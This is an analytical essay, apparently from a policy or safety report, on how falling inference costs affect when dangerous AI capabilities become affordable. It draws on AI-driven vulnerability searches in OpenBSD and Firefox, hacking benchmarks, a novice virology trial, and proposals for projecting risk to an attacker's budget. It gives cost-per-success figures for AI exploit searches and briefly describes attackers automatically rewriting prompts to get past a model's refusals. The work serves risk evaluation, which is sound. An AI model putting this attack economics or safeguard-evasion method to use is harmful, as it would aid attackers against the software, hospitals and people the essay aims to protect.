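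*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found that the quality-adjusted price per token fell much more slowly between January 2025 and July 2026, by about 40% a year, or a factor of 1.7. Zhu's index covers the whole market, including many models that a buyer looking for the lowest price would ignore.

The price per completed task is closer to what an attacker pays, but Zhu could not determine whether it was rising or falling. The first version of the paper reported that this price had stopped falling, but a revision withdrew the finding. When Zhu compared prices within overlapping seven-month periods, the price per task appeared to more than double each year. With 13-month periods and data for fewer months, it appeared to fall by 38% a year. Both estimates were so uncertain that the price could have moved either way.

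One reason is that Zhu's data included only one measurement of how many tokens each model used per task, made in July or August 2026. The calculation applied that number to every earlier month, so it could not show whether a model became more or less efficient. It also covered only 14 of the 87 models behind Epoch AI's estimate of a 13-fold fall, so it can't confirm or refute that estimate.

### When a $1 million attack costs $10,000

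Suppose testers find that a model can complete a hazardous task, but only at a cost of $1 million. If the cost falls by a factor of r each year, the time until it drops from C₀ to C₁ is

t = log(C₀/C₁) / log(r).

A fall from $1 million to $10,000 is a hundredfold, so at a tenfold yearly fall it takes exactly two years.

| Yearly fall in cost | Cost after one year | Time until it costs $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
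| 13-fold | $77,000 | 1.8 years |
| 10-fold | $100,000 | 2 years |
| 5-fold | $200,000 | 2.9 years |
| 1.7-fold | $590,000 | 8.7 years |
| No fall | $1 million | never |

The last row is a real possibility, at least for a while. In the final seven months of Zhu's main period, the quality-adjusted price per token did not fall. The price of any particular model falls by only about 7% a year in Zhu's data. Most of the improvement comes from new models that offer more for a similar price.

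A finding that one model needs $1 million to do a task could remain roughly correct for years, unless attackers find better ways to use that model. But a claim that no AI system can do the task for $10,000 might be false within two years, because a newer model may be far more efficient. A developer deciding whether to release the current model needs only the narrower finding, though it will have to test the next model separately. The broader claim is the one a government needs when deciding how soon hospitals must have stronger defences.

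An error in the starting price matters too. ARC Prize's estimates for o3 varied by a factor of ten. If the attack costs $100,000 rather than $1 million, its cost will reach $10,000 one year sooner if costs fall tenfold a year, and 1.4 years sooner if they fall fivefold.

Some dangerous abilities will appear without such warning. Epoch AI notes that further training has let models do tasks that were previously impossible with any amount of inference compute. There are no earlier prices from which to forecast the cost of such a task, and it may be cheap as soon as a model can do it. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that leading models complete tasks at the edge of their ability, where they succeed half the time, for about 3% of what a person would cost. If hazardous tasks are similar, one that would take $1 million of skilled human work might cost only about $30,000 when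 a model first becomes able to do it.

Testers can use the same arithmetic to decide how long to rely on a result. For an attack to stay above an attacker's budget B for T years, its cost today must be more than

B × r<sup>T</sup>.

If an attacker has $10,000, far less than a state could spend, and the cost of an attack falls tenfold each year, the attack must cost more than $32,000 today to stay unaffordable for six months, $100,000 for a year, and $1 million for two years. If the cost is below the figure for the next scheduled test, testers should either bring that test forward or treat the attack as already affordable. Otherwise they risk relying on an outdated estimate, as users of DES did. The evidence does not settle on one rate of decline, so testers should assume a fast one when the harm would be severe. At a 31-fold yearly fall, the attack must cost more than $310,000 today to stay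 unaffordable for a year.

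## Software flaws and laboratory biology: where computation can and cannot replace other work

Cheaper computation makes an attack affordable only if computation is most of what the attacker pays for. When a model searches a program for flaws, tokens account for nearly all of the cost. Someone trying to make a virus also needs a laboratory, materials and weeks of practical work, and cheaper tokens don't reduce the cost of any of these.

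### A thousand runs on one operating system

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, April 2026) describes how Anthropic used Mythos Preview to look for previously unknown software flaws. Researchers gave the model a program and its source code on an isolated computer and asked it to find a security vulnerability. To avoid finding the same flaw hundreds of times, they pointed each run at a different file, starting with the files the model rated most likely to contain a flaw. Another copy of the model then reviewed the reports and filtered out minor problems.

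One target was OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security that often runs on firewalls. About 1,000 runs cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings. The most serious was a 27-year-old flaw that would let an attacker crash machines remotely, and the run that found it cost less than $50. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a video-processing program that researchers had already tested very thoroughly, cost about $10,000 and found several important flaws.

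Finding a flaw is only part of an attack. Several thousand scans of Linux found flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but the model could not turn any of them into a working remote attack. It did build attacks that start from an ordinary user's account on the same machine.

These are Anthropic's own figures, and outsiders could check few of them at the time. More than 99% of the flaws still had no fix, so the company withheld the details.

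### Why the lucky run is the wrong price

The whole OpenBSD search cost up to $20,000, and the run that succeeded cost up to $50. Carlini and colleagues warn that the lower figure "only makes sense with full hindsight", because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

The cost of the successful run is also a poor measure of the task's difficulty. If only one run in 10,000 had found the flaw, that run might still have cost $50, but the whole search would have cost $200,000.

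Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* gives two more examples, from tests of a leading model on the company's own hacking challenges. The table compares them with the OpenBSD search, where only the most serious flaw counts as a success.

| Task | Success rate | Average cost per run | Cost of a successful run | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption challenge | 1.7% | $3.81 | $2.87 | $224 |
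| Network challenge | 4.16% | $40.18 | $7.15 | $965 |
| Serious flaw in OpenBSD | about 0.1% | under $20 | under $50 | under $20,000 |

On the network challenge, a successful run cost less than a fifth of the average, presumably because failed runs continued until they reached a limit. A tester who reported $7.15 as the cost of the attack would have understated it by a factor of 135.

An actor can afford an attack, on average, if

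cost per run / success rate ≤ what the actor can pay.

At $40.18 per run and a 4.16% success rate, the network challenge costs an average of about $966 per success. If runs are independent, a teenager with $100 could pay for two runs and have an 8% chance of at least one success. Someone with $1,000 could pay for 24 runs and have a 64% chance. A 95% chance takes 71 runs, or about $2,850. A small criminal group could easily afford this attack, even though only about 4% of runs succeed.

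The result is only as reliable as the estimated success rate. One success in 1,000 independent runs is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true cost per success anywhere from about $3,600 to $790,000. This range assumes independent attempts at one task, but each OpenBSD run examined a different file. The cost also depends on what counts as a success. If an attacker could use any of 40 findings, the cost would fall below $500 per finding, but many of the lesser findings may be useless to an attacker.

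Irregular's *FrontierCyber* cautions that the results of searching live software depend on the choice of system, the timing, the tools, the operator and luck. The $20,000 is therefore the cost of one search rather than a standard price for a flaw in an operating system.

The cost per success also applies only to the model tested. Anthropic's earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned known flaws in part of the Firefox browser into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. If the number of attempts and the cost of each were similar, the cost per success fell about 90-fold. The test left out some of the browser's normal defences.

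### What OpenAI disclosed about Astra's budget

When OpenAI placed Astra at its Critical level for cybersecurity on 1 September 2026, it reported that the model used "far fewer output tokens" than GPT-5.6 Sol on one test. The announcement gave no budget in tokens, money or hours for the evidence behind the decision.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days later, disclosed part of it. Company experts had asked Astra to break into a widely used browser and an operating system through unreported flaws. The experts supervised the tests for safety but could not suggest ideas. Astra worked at its highest reasoning setting, Ultra, with up to 64 subagents, extra copies of the model that take on parts of the task.

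Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. On the operating system, it went from an ordinary user's account to full control within 12 hours. OpenAI's account of these two tests omits the number of tokens, the cost and the number of attempts.

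The hours allow a rough estimate of the cost. In AISI's Zero Energy tests, GPT-6 Astra cost about $10 an hour. If each of the 64 subagents cost that much and worked throughout, the browser attack would have cost about $26,000 and the operating-system attack at most about $8,000. The true figures could be much lower if few subagents were active, or higher if the Ultra setting uses tokens faster. Any failed attempts by OpenAI would also raise the cost per success. Even so, a state could afford many times this estimate.

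The missing budgets matter more for interpreting an apparent disagreement between OpenAI's results and Irregular's. Irregular also tested Astra before its release, on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, but neither solved any of the seven challenges in the hardest group, "Elite", and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI may have succeeded against hardened targets because it spent more, but easier targets or better tools could also explain the difference. If the budgets were reported, readers could at least check the first explanation.

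Irregular estimated that Astra's cost per success was about a third of GPT-5.6 Sol's, assuming the same price per token for both. Adamczewski and Bloom found in their mathematics tests that Astra's actual price was nearly twice as high, so the saving in money was probably closer to a third than to two-thirds. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reported no saving for the previous release, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose cost per success was similar to GPT-5.5's or slightly higher.

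### The price of checking an attempt

Searches like Anthropic's work because testing an attempt takes almost no effort. A program crashing or a protected file opening is a very reliable sign that the attempt succeeded. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes ExploitBench, a benchmark that divides an attack into 16 abilities and checks each with a program rather than a human or AI judge. The checks repeat the attack under varied conditions, so a model can't pass by copying an answer that worked once.

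Some software flaws are harder to confirm than others. Standard tools reliably detect errors in how a program handles memory, and all 112 such reports that Anthropic sent to Firefox's developers were genuine. But a login page that admits the wrong person may run without any visible error. Someone has to know what the page was supposed to do to recognize the flaw, so Carlini and colleagues could not check these flaws nearly as reliably.

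Anthropic also paid security professionals to review reports before sending them to the developers of the affected software. In 198 reviews, their severity ratings matched the model's exactly 89% of the time and were within one level 98% of the time. Human review takes time, and Carlini and colleagues expect they may eventually have to relax the requirement for it. An attacker doesn't need this review, because one flaw that works is enough.

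In laboratory biology, checking an attempt means carrying it out. Suppose that each attempt costs c to generate and v to check, and works with probability p. The cost per success is then

(c + v) / p.

Suppose an attempt costs $10 in tokens and works one time in 1,000. If a computer can check each attempt for almost nothing, a success costs about $10,000. If each check takes $5,000 of laboratory work, a success costs about $5 million. A tenfold fall in token prices would cut the cost of a success to about $1,000 with computer checks, but would save only $9,000 per success with laboratory checks.

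More inference compute could still help the biologist by making each attempt better. If longer reasoning raised the success rate from one in 1,000 to one in 100, the cost would fall from $5 million to about $500,000. For a biological task, testers should therefore ask how much a larger budget improves the model's best answer, because the chance that one of 10,000 answers is right matters little to someone who can afford to test only five.

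### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The best public evidence on novices comes from a trial that ran from June to August 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with GPT-5 added in August. The developers' filters for dangerous content were off.

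Participants worked alone on five tasks that together model how a virus is made from its known genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and the participants had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The researchers mainly wanted to know how many would complete the three central tasks.

Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance.

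So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The researchers also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI modestly reducing the chance of success, having no effect, or raising it to as much as 2.6 times what it was without AI. This analysis deserves less weight than the main comparison because the researchers chose it after seeing the results.

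Other results also suggested that AI helped. People with AI succeeded more often at growing cells (69% versus 55%), though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. They also succeeded about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

In the trial's DNA assembly task, the models often suggested incorrect sequences and materials, and users couldn't tell good answers from bad ones. People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Participants were allowed unlimited attempts at each task, but only within 39 four-hour sessions.

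The trial did not vary inference compute. Participants chose how much to use the models, and their totals over the eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens. The highest total was about a fiftieth of what GPT-6.2 Astra used in a median run on AISI's Zero Energy network. Heavier users were not clearly more successful at growing cells, but this is weak evidence because people who were struggling may have asked for more help. The comparison also can't show what would have happened if the models had used a hundred times as much computation on each answer.

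The result also does not apply to the models of 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst-case estimate, because models, tools and users' skills are improving. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 56% on a written test of virology troubleshooting, where human experts averaged 22%. But models were already beating experts on some written biology tests when the trial began, and using them still gave no clear advantage in the laboratory. Another trial with current models would be much more informative than another written test.

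### When a wrong answer passes the check

A verifier that is easy to run but unreliable limits what repeated attempts can achieve. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) demonstrated this with simple programming problems in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They let models keep trying until a solution passed a basic set of tests, then used a much larger set to check whether it was correct.

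The ceiling follows from a short calculation. Suppose that each attempt is correct with probability p, and wrong but accepted with probability f. The searcher stops at the first accepted answer. With enough attempts, the chance that this answer is correct approaches

p / (p + f).

The formula does not include the number of attempts, so if p is 2% and f is 1%, two-thirds of accepted answers will be correct whether the searcher makes 1,000 attempts or a million. A model that gets 90% of problems right on the first attempt will always do better.

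Stroebl and colleagues found that weaker models produced more of these false successes, and that some could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. When wrong answers that were accepted were penalized, the best number of attempts was often below ten. Easy problems tend to yield a correct answer early, so later acceptances come mostly from hard problems, where wrong answers are more common. If a false success did more harm than a correct answer did good, the best number of attempts for some weak models was zero.

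These were 2024 models, but unreliable verifiers are still a problem. In 2026 OpenAI found that the public grader for SEC-bench Pro, which tests whether models can find flaws in browser software, could not accurately determine whether a model had found the intended flaw. OpenAI had to add an AI agent to investigate each result.

A verifier can also be too strict for a dangerous-capability evaluation. In ExploitGym, another benchmark that Cheng and colleagues describe, a model has to break into a program and retrieve a hidden text. Mythos Preview retrieved 226 of the texts within a two-hour limit, but only 157 counted as successes because the other 69 used a different flaw from the intended one. That rule makes sense for measuring a specific skill, but an attacker can use any flaw that works. However, the programs are old versions, so testers should check whether the alternative flaws still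 exist in current software before counting all 226, since some may not.

The harm done by a false success depends on what the attacker loses by acting on it. A hacker with a copy of the target can run a faulty attack, see it fail within seconds and resume the search, so false successes no longer limit what more computation can achieve. Someone who relies on a faulty laboratory protocol may lose weeks.

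### Could simulation or automated laboratories replace the bench?

Someone could reply that biology only looks different because checking its results is still slow. If a computer could simulate an experiment accurately, a model could test thousands of designs and send only the most promising to a laboratory.

This could reduce the cost enormously. Suppose the simulation passes every design that works, along with some that don't, and let q be the share of passed designs that really work. The laboratory then has to test 1/q designs per success, on average, instead of 1/p. Ignoring the cost of running the simulation, the cost per success becomes

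c/p + v/q.

In the invented example, a simulation with a q of 20% would reduce the cost from $5 million to $35,000, of which $10,000 is for tokens. Computation would then be a substantial part of the cost, and a larger inference budget would matter much more. But if q were only 0.2%, the cost would still be about $2.5 million.

The value of q may also fall as the search goes on, because a long search can find designs that exploit the simulation's mistakes. OpenAI retired a test for roughly this reason. It had asked models to design DNA sequences that bind strongly to certain proteins, and had scored the sequences using another program's predictions. OpenAI concluded that it would become harder to tell whether a model was improving at biology or copying the program's errors.

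Another retired test shows that confident predictions can be misleading. Each question contained five similar proteins that the structure-prediction program AlphaFold 2 had rated very likely to bind to a target, but only one of the five did so in the laboratory. Astra answered none of the questions correctly. OpenAI had deliberately chosen difficult cases, so q may usually be higher.

OpenAI now relies on four tests that compare a model's predictions with mostly unpublished experimental results. Astra scored below the warning level on all four. For example, it scored 0.40 on predicting how small changes affect a protein's function, against a warning level of 0.60. OpenAI set these preliminary levels partly by surveying 14 outside experts. These scores suggest that Astra's predictions could not yet replace most laboratory checks, though they don't rule out better predictions from specialised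 biological software.

Automated laboratories would help differently, by reducing v and the need for manual skill. OpenAI's advisers named laboratory automation as one of the main bottlenecks to the most serious biological threats. Hong and colleagues note that their results may not hold for models connected to such tools.

Even in an automated laboratory, experiments on cells have to wait for the cells to grow. If each experiment takes a week and the laboratory can run 100 at a time, 10,000 experiments take nearly two years, whereas someone with enough computers could run 10,000 hacking attempts in a day. To run the experiments, an attacker would also need to own the laboratory or persuade its operator to accept the work, which is much easier for a state than for a novice.

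Testers should therefore reassess a biological task when checking becomes cheaper, not only when tokens become cheaper. If automation cut the cost of each check in the invented example from $5,000 to $50, the cost per success would fall from $5 million to $60,000, even without a simulation or a change in token prices.

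## Gemini 3 Deep Think and the proposal to project risk at higher budgets

Google sells a mode called Deep Think that lets its Gemini models use more inference compute on each question. When the company upgraded Deep Think in February 2026 without publishing safety results, people disagreed about whether a larger inference budget requires new tests. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, responded by proposing a way to estimate what models could do at budgets that no tester can afford.

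### What Google released, and when it reported on safety

An earlier version had its own model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (1 August 2025), which briefly describes the model's abilities, limits and safety tests. That version warranted separate testing because, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), it was the first model to reach the company's early-warning level for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google could not at first rule out that it had crossed the capability threshold itself, but concluded after further analysis that it had not.

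Gemini 3 Pro followed in November 2025, with Deep Think as an optional mode. Google said in *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* that safety testers would get the mode before subscribers. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) has one sentence on severe risks from Deep Think, which reports results "consistent with" those for the model without it.

The upgrade came out on 12 February 2026 (9to5Google, 2026), and Google AI Ultra subscribers could use it that day. Google's announcement, *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, gives scores of 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to the puzzles that o3 had solved, and 48.4% on Humanity's Last Exam. The announcement contains no safety results, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026) covers only how the company measured the scores.

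Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, asked on social media whether he had missed the safety documentation, and said that skipping it after such a jump in capability "seems nuts". He worried that companies would learn to disclose nothing, because only companies that disclosed risks drew criticism. He had been one of the critics. Two days before the release, Fortune (2026) quoted him disputing OpenAI's position that the criteria in its safety plan were ambiguous.

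According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, Google corrected its initial statement to say that its framework did not strictly require a new assessment, but that it had done additional safety testing and would soon share the results. Google's rule is to reassess a new version that has "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", which leaves the company to decide what counts as material. A large gain on puzzles is a good reason to check for a large gain in hazardous abilities, though one does not necessarily imply the other.

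Google DeepMind published the results later that month in its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), which reports a full evaluation of a newer model, mostly in Deep Think mode. Google found that the model had not crossed any of the company's thresholds. The model was already past the early-warning level in cybersecurity, so Google tested it there with and without Deep Think. After accounting for inference costs, Google found that the model did considerably worse with Deep Think than without it. Even with a lot of inference compute, Deep Think showed no sign of greater hacking ability.

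That is reassuring about the product, although subscribers already had it by then. The card doesn't state the budgets in tokens or dollars, so nobody outside Google can tell how much computation the company tried before concluding that more did not help.

### Brown's diagnosis

Noam Brown (not the Brown of *Large Language Monkeys*) thought the critics had missed the real problem, which was that developers and safety organisations still treated capability as a fixed property of a model when it depended on inference compute. Mowshowitz quotes his first remarks, in which Brown claimed that capabilities "far beyond" Deep Think's were already available to anyone willing to build a scaffold. A scaffold is software that makes many calls to a model and combines the results, for example by having the model criticise several of its own answers and then write a better one.

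Brown developed the argument in a June 2026 essay. If outsiders could probably get similar results by combining many calls to models already on sale, Google should have tested for those abilities before it released Gemini 3 Pro. In that case, releasing Deep Think would mainly have made a good scaffold available to casual users. Brown works for one of Google's main competitors, and the argument would excuse similar releases by OpenAI. But it would also require every developer to test each ordinary model at budgets far above those most customers use.

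In his first reply, Mowshowitz also believed that the upgrade was only a better scaffold, but he argued that Google should still have done more testing. If outsiders could already build an equally good scaffold, Gemini 3 Pro should have been tested with one from the start, as should Claude and ChatGPT. If Google's scaffold was appreciably better than what others could build, it needed its own tests. He also disputed that convenience was minor, arguing that much of the difficulty of using a large budget is working out how to spend it well. A product that turns $1,000 into $1,000 worth of useful computation therefore gives a malicious user a real advantage.

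Deep Think was a poor example of Brown's point. According to Mowshowitz, the upgraded version ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, a new model that Google released separately soon afterwards. The ARC-AGI-2 scores suggest that the new model accounted for most of the improvement. The November figures come from *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*.

| Model | ARC-AGI-2 score | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 31.1% | not given |
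| The same with Deep Think, preview | 45.1% | 100 times as much |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 77% | $0.96 per puzzle |
| Upgraded Deep Think (February 2026) | 84.6% | not given |

Spending 100 times as much on the old model raised the score by 14 percentage points, while switching to the new model without Deep Think raised it by 46. The newsletter Latent Space also described the upgraded Deep Think as 82% cheaper per task, presumably compared with the preview, so extra computation can't explain its higher score.

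If Mowshowitz is right about the underlying model, Google gave subscribers a new model, in its most powerful mode, before publishing any safety results for it. That would strengthen Calvin's complaint and weaken Brown's defence of this release. But Brown's general claim doesn't depend on Deep Think. AISI's hacking tests, in which all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, are better evidence for it.

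### Replacing one score with a curve

Brown wants developers to plot performance against tokens, cost or time instead of reporting a single score. Time matters most when the defender will fix the flaw within a week.

Testers would measure the curve at budgets they can afford, then project it to what a state could spend and report the uncertainty. Brown estimates that a state could spend more than $10 million on a single task. In the abstract of *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a 2026 talk at the ICML machine-learning conference, he also calls for developers' safety frameworks to account for "realistic high-compute use".

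Testers can't afford to test directly at a state's budget. Five runs at $10 million each would cost $50 million for one task, and the roughly 300 failed runs needed to rule out a 1% success rate would cost $3 billion. Testers are already struggling with much smaller bills. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that rising computing costs are straining their budgets, and that some get far less time than they used to for studying a model before its release.

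Tommaso Cerruti, who is affiliated with ETH Zürich, makes a similar proposal in *Safety Evals Should Project Test-Time Compute* (2026), but pays more attention to how an attacker would behave. An attacker can generate many versions of a request, use another model to improve them, and put more computation into whichever approaches seem promising. A model that refuses harmful requests in an ordinary test may comply after such a search. Testers therefore have to estimate how much computation an attacker needs both to get past the safeguards and to complete the task.

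Cerruti also wants every safety claim to state the conditions under which it holds. "The model cannot break into a hardened server" would become something like "an attacker with $10,000, using the public version and automatically rewritten prompts, has less than a 1% chance of breaking into this type of server". A reader can then see that the claim doesn't cover an attacker with $1 million, or one who has stolen the model's weights and removed its safeguards.

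### A worked projection

Suppose that a model succeeds in 20% of runs with 1 million tokens and 35% with 10 million. (These numbers are invented.) A simple way to project further is to assume that the log-odds of success, ln(P/(1 − P)), rise by the same amount with every tenfold increase in budget. Gundlach and colleagues used the same scale in their price estimates, and a straight line on it approaches 100% without ever passing it. The log-odds are −1.39 at 20% and −0.62 at 35%, so each tenfold increase adds 0.77. Going from 1 million tokens to 10 billion takes four such increases, which gives

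−1.39 + 4 × 0.77 = 1.69,

or a success rate of about 84%.

But suppose the model can never exceed 45%, because the remaining tasks require knowledge it lacks. A curve with that ceiling can pass through the same two measurements. The table compares the two projections, with costs based on the $800 to $2,300 per billion tokens implied by AISI's tests.

| Tokens | Approximate cost | Straight line in log-odds | Plateau at 45% |
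|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $1 to $2 | 20% | 20% |
| 10 million | $8 to $23 | 35% | 35% |
| 100 million | $80 to $230 | 54% | 42% |
| 1 billion | $800 to $2,300 | 71% | 44% |
| 10 billion | $8,000 to $23,000 | 84% | 45% |
| 10 trillion | $8 million to $23 million | 98% | 45% |

If the other curve were correct, the straight line would be wrong by 39 percentage points at 10 billion tokens. If the developer's threshold were a 50% success rate, the straight line would put the model over it before 100 million tokens, and the other curve never would. The two measurements give no reason to prefer either curve.

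A state could afford far more than even 10 billion tokens. At these prices, $10 million buys between 4 and 12 trillion, so testers would have measured one tenfold increase in tokens and projected across nearly six more.

Sampling error adds to the uncertainty. If each of the two success rates came from 100 separate runs, the 95% interval for the projected 84% success rate at 10 billion tokens would run from 37% to 98%, even if the straight line were exactly right. With 1,000 runs at each budget, it would narrow to between 73% and 92%. Reporting 84% without the interval would greatly overstate the projection's precision.

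Another measurement, at 100 million tokens, would help more than a more sophisticated formula. The two curves differ by about 12 points there, and roughly 150 independent runs would usually be enough to tell them apart. At the prices in the table, those runs would cost between $12,000 and $35,000. They would not rule out a plateau at 60% or 70%, so testers should publish projections with several possible ceilings.

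### Do the curves keep rising?

There are serious arguments for expecting a plateau. In a comment on *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* (January 2025), a post by Ryan Kidd, the writer Gwern compares searching at inference time to a stimulant that raises the score at once "but asymptotes hard". He argues that if search alone were enough, computers would have solved chess in the 1960s, when they could already examine more positions than a grandmaster does. Beyond some point, a better model helps more than a longer search. The ARC-AGI-2 scores are consistent with this. Applying the straight-line method to the two Gemini 3 Pro results suggests that the old model would have needed about 200 million times its usual budget to match the upgraded Deep Think, or about $2 million per puzzle even if the usual budget were one cent. A better scaffold might have matched it for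 less, but waiting three months for a new model was cheaper than either approach.

In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher If You Let The AIs Use Adequate Labor* (2026), Joel Becker of METR describes other researchers who expected a plateau that did not appear. METR staff tested models on RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning research tasks, and assumed that progress would soon level off because the models of the time seemed so clumsy. When they collected more data, scores kept rising. Scores from a single attempt did level off, but scores from a series of fresh attempts did not, because the model could see its score on each task and keep the best result.

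This makes RE-Bench an unusually favourable case, because few attackers get a running score. A reader commented on Becker's post that keeping the best of many attempts should give logarithmic returns at most. Becker acknowledges that METR doesn't know where the limits are. He expects more tokens to help most with large software projects that can be split into parts, and with experiments where it is easy to try many options.

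Extra computation improved Deep Think's puzzle scores but did not improve its results in Google's hacking tests. Testers therefore have to measure how performance changes with computation on the hazardous task itself, or on one that closely resembles it, rather than extrapolate from a convenient benchmark.

### Agents that work for a year

Brown acknowledges that his method is difficult to apply to agents that can work on a task for a year. Testers can save time by running many short attempts in parallel, but they can't shorten a single year-long attempt. By the time it finishes, the developer will probably have replaced the model several times.

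GPT-6 Astra cost about $10 an hour in AISI's Zero Energy tests. At that rate, one agent running continuously would spend about $88,000 a year and take 114 years to spend $10 million. A state that wanted to spend $10 million within a year would have to run more than 100 agents at once and get them to cooperate. Testing one agent over a weekend would provide little evidence of how well those agents would cooperate.

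Astra's median Zero Energy run lasted 42.6 hours, and a year is about 200 times longer. Although that is only a little over two tenfold steps on a logarithmic scale, shorter runs provide no data on two ways a year-long run could depart from the projection. The agent might fail in month three for reasons that never arise in the first two days, such as losing track of its plan or building on an early mistake. It might also do better than projected if it learned the target's habits or wrote tools that made later work easier.

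One partial remedy is to start agents from prepared states that resemble the middle of a long project. As with milestones, the result is only as good as the prepared states. Developers could also keep testing after release, with runs lasting months, and tighten the safeguards if the results are worse than projected, though that would come too late for a model whose weights are already public.

### Whose budget to use

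Performance can be projected to any budget, so someone has to choose how far to go. Brown first suggested asking what a model could do with $1,000 and a really good scaffold. That is a reasonable budget for an individual, and testers can often measure performance at it directly. His figure of $10 million is meant for a state. The right budget depends on the harm. Google's threshold for biological and chemical weapons, for instance, concerns "low to medium resourced actors", so success at a state's budget would not count towards it.

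What an attacker could spend is only an upper limit, because most attackers have other uses for the money. Cerruti assumes economically rational adversaries, who will pay a lot if the likely reward justifies it. If success is worth V to the attacker and P(b) is the chance of success with budget b, the attacker's expected profit is

P(b) × V − b.

In the invented projection, with the straight line and the higher price, raising the budget from 1 billion to 10 billion tokens costs about $21,000 more and adds 13 percentage points to the chance of success. That is worth paying if V is more than about $160,000. Raising it again to 100 billion tokens costs another $207,000 and adds only 8 points, which is worth paying only if V is more than about $2.7 million. A gang hoping for a $1 million ransom would pay for the first increase but not the second, even if it had the cash.

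This reasoning doesn't apply to an attacker who wants to cause harm for its own sake, or to a state for which a rival's military secrets may be worth almost any price. For those actors, testers should set the budget at the most the attacker could spend. They should do the same when they don't know what the attacker stands to gain.

Kidd argues that high costs protect the public. When he wrote, o3 was still very expensive to run, and he thought a terrorist group that stole such a model would struggle to get much work out of it. Among states, he expected the one with the most chips and electricity to gain the most. He was right that an attacker's budget affects how much it can do with a model, but the price of getting o3's results later fell, which showed how short-lived that protection can be.

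### What the same money would buy in human work

A state with $10 million could also hire people. At an assumed $200 an hour, the money pays for 50,000 hours, or about 25 specialists for a year. If that team could carry out the attack anyway, an AI system that does it for the same price adds little to the danger.

Google's cybersecurity assessment already uses a version of this comparison. The company studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the previous 15 years, asked experts what each phase cost, and estimated how much of the work AI could automate. It then interprets test results by asking how much a model would reduce an attacker's costs.

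Testers could apply Becker's definition of "adequate" labour more widely. It requires letting an AI use tokens until its performance stops improving or, where cost matters, until it has cost more than a person would for the same task. Many benchmarks stop far earlier. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, each task would take a person a few hours and cost hundreds of dollars, but running the models costs a few dollars at most. In the original tests on PaperBench, where the task is to reproduce published research, people scored about twice as high as the best AI but had four times as long.

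A generous limit is not enough if the model doesn't use it. PostTrainBench gives an agent ten hours to improve a small language model, but several leading models stopped after two to four hours on average, even though longer runs tended to score higher. Testers should therefore report both the limit and how much of it the model used, and try instructing the model to continue.

For hacking tasks, the cost of hiring a human expert would often justify a much larger budget than testers use. The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours, or $4,000 at the assumed rate, while a successful attack by Mythos Preview cost an estimated $130 to $270. If a model failed on a $270 budget, a tester using Becker's yardstick would have to raise the budget to nearly 15 times that amount before concluding that a person was cheaper.

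The yardstick works less well as an upper limit. Becker proposed it to measure how useful AI is, and someone buying useful work can usually choose between a person and a machine, but many attackers can't. Few virologists would help a terrorist group at any price, and one the group approached might go to the police. For that group, an AI system that costs twice as much as an expert could still make an attack possible.

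Even a state may not be able to hire enough experts quickly, because skilled hackers take years to train and those already trained have other work. A state that can run 1,000 copies of a model may be able to attack 1,000 targets in the same month, which it could not do with any salary budget. The objection is strongest for a single attack by a state that already employs capable people and has little need for speed. In that case, testers should compare the AI with the state's existing team and count only the improvement.

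### When every model crosses the line

Projecting to very large budgets also makes models look alike. Suppose an older model succeeds in 5% of runs at 10 million tokens, compared with 35% for the newer model in the invented example. If the log-odds of success rise at the same rate for both, the straight line gives the older model an 84% chance of success at 10 trillion tokens and the newer one 98%. Both would exceed a 50% threshold set at a state's budget, and perhaps every model released in the past few years would too.

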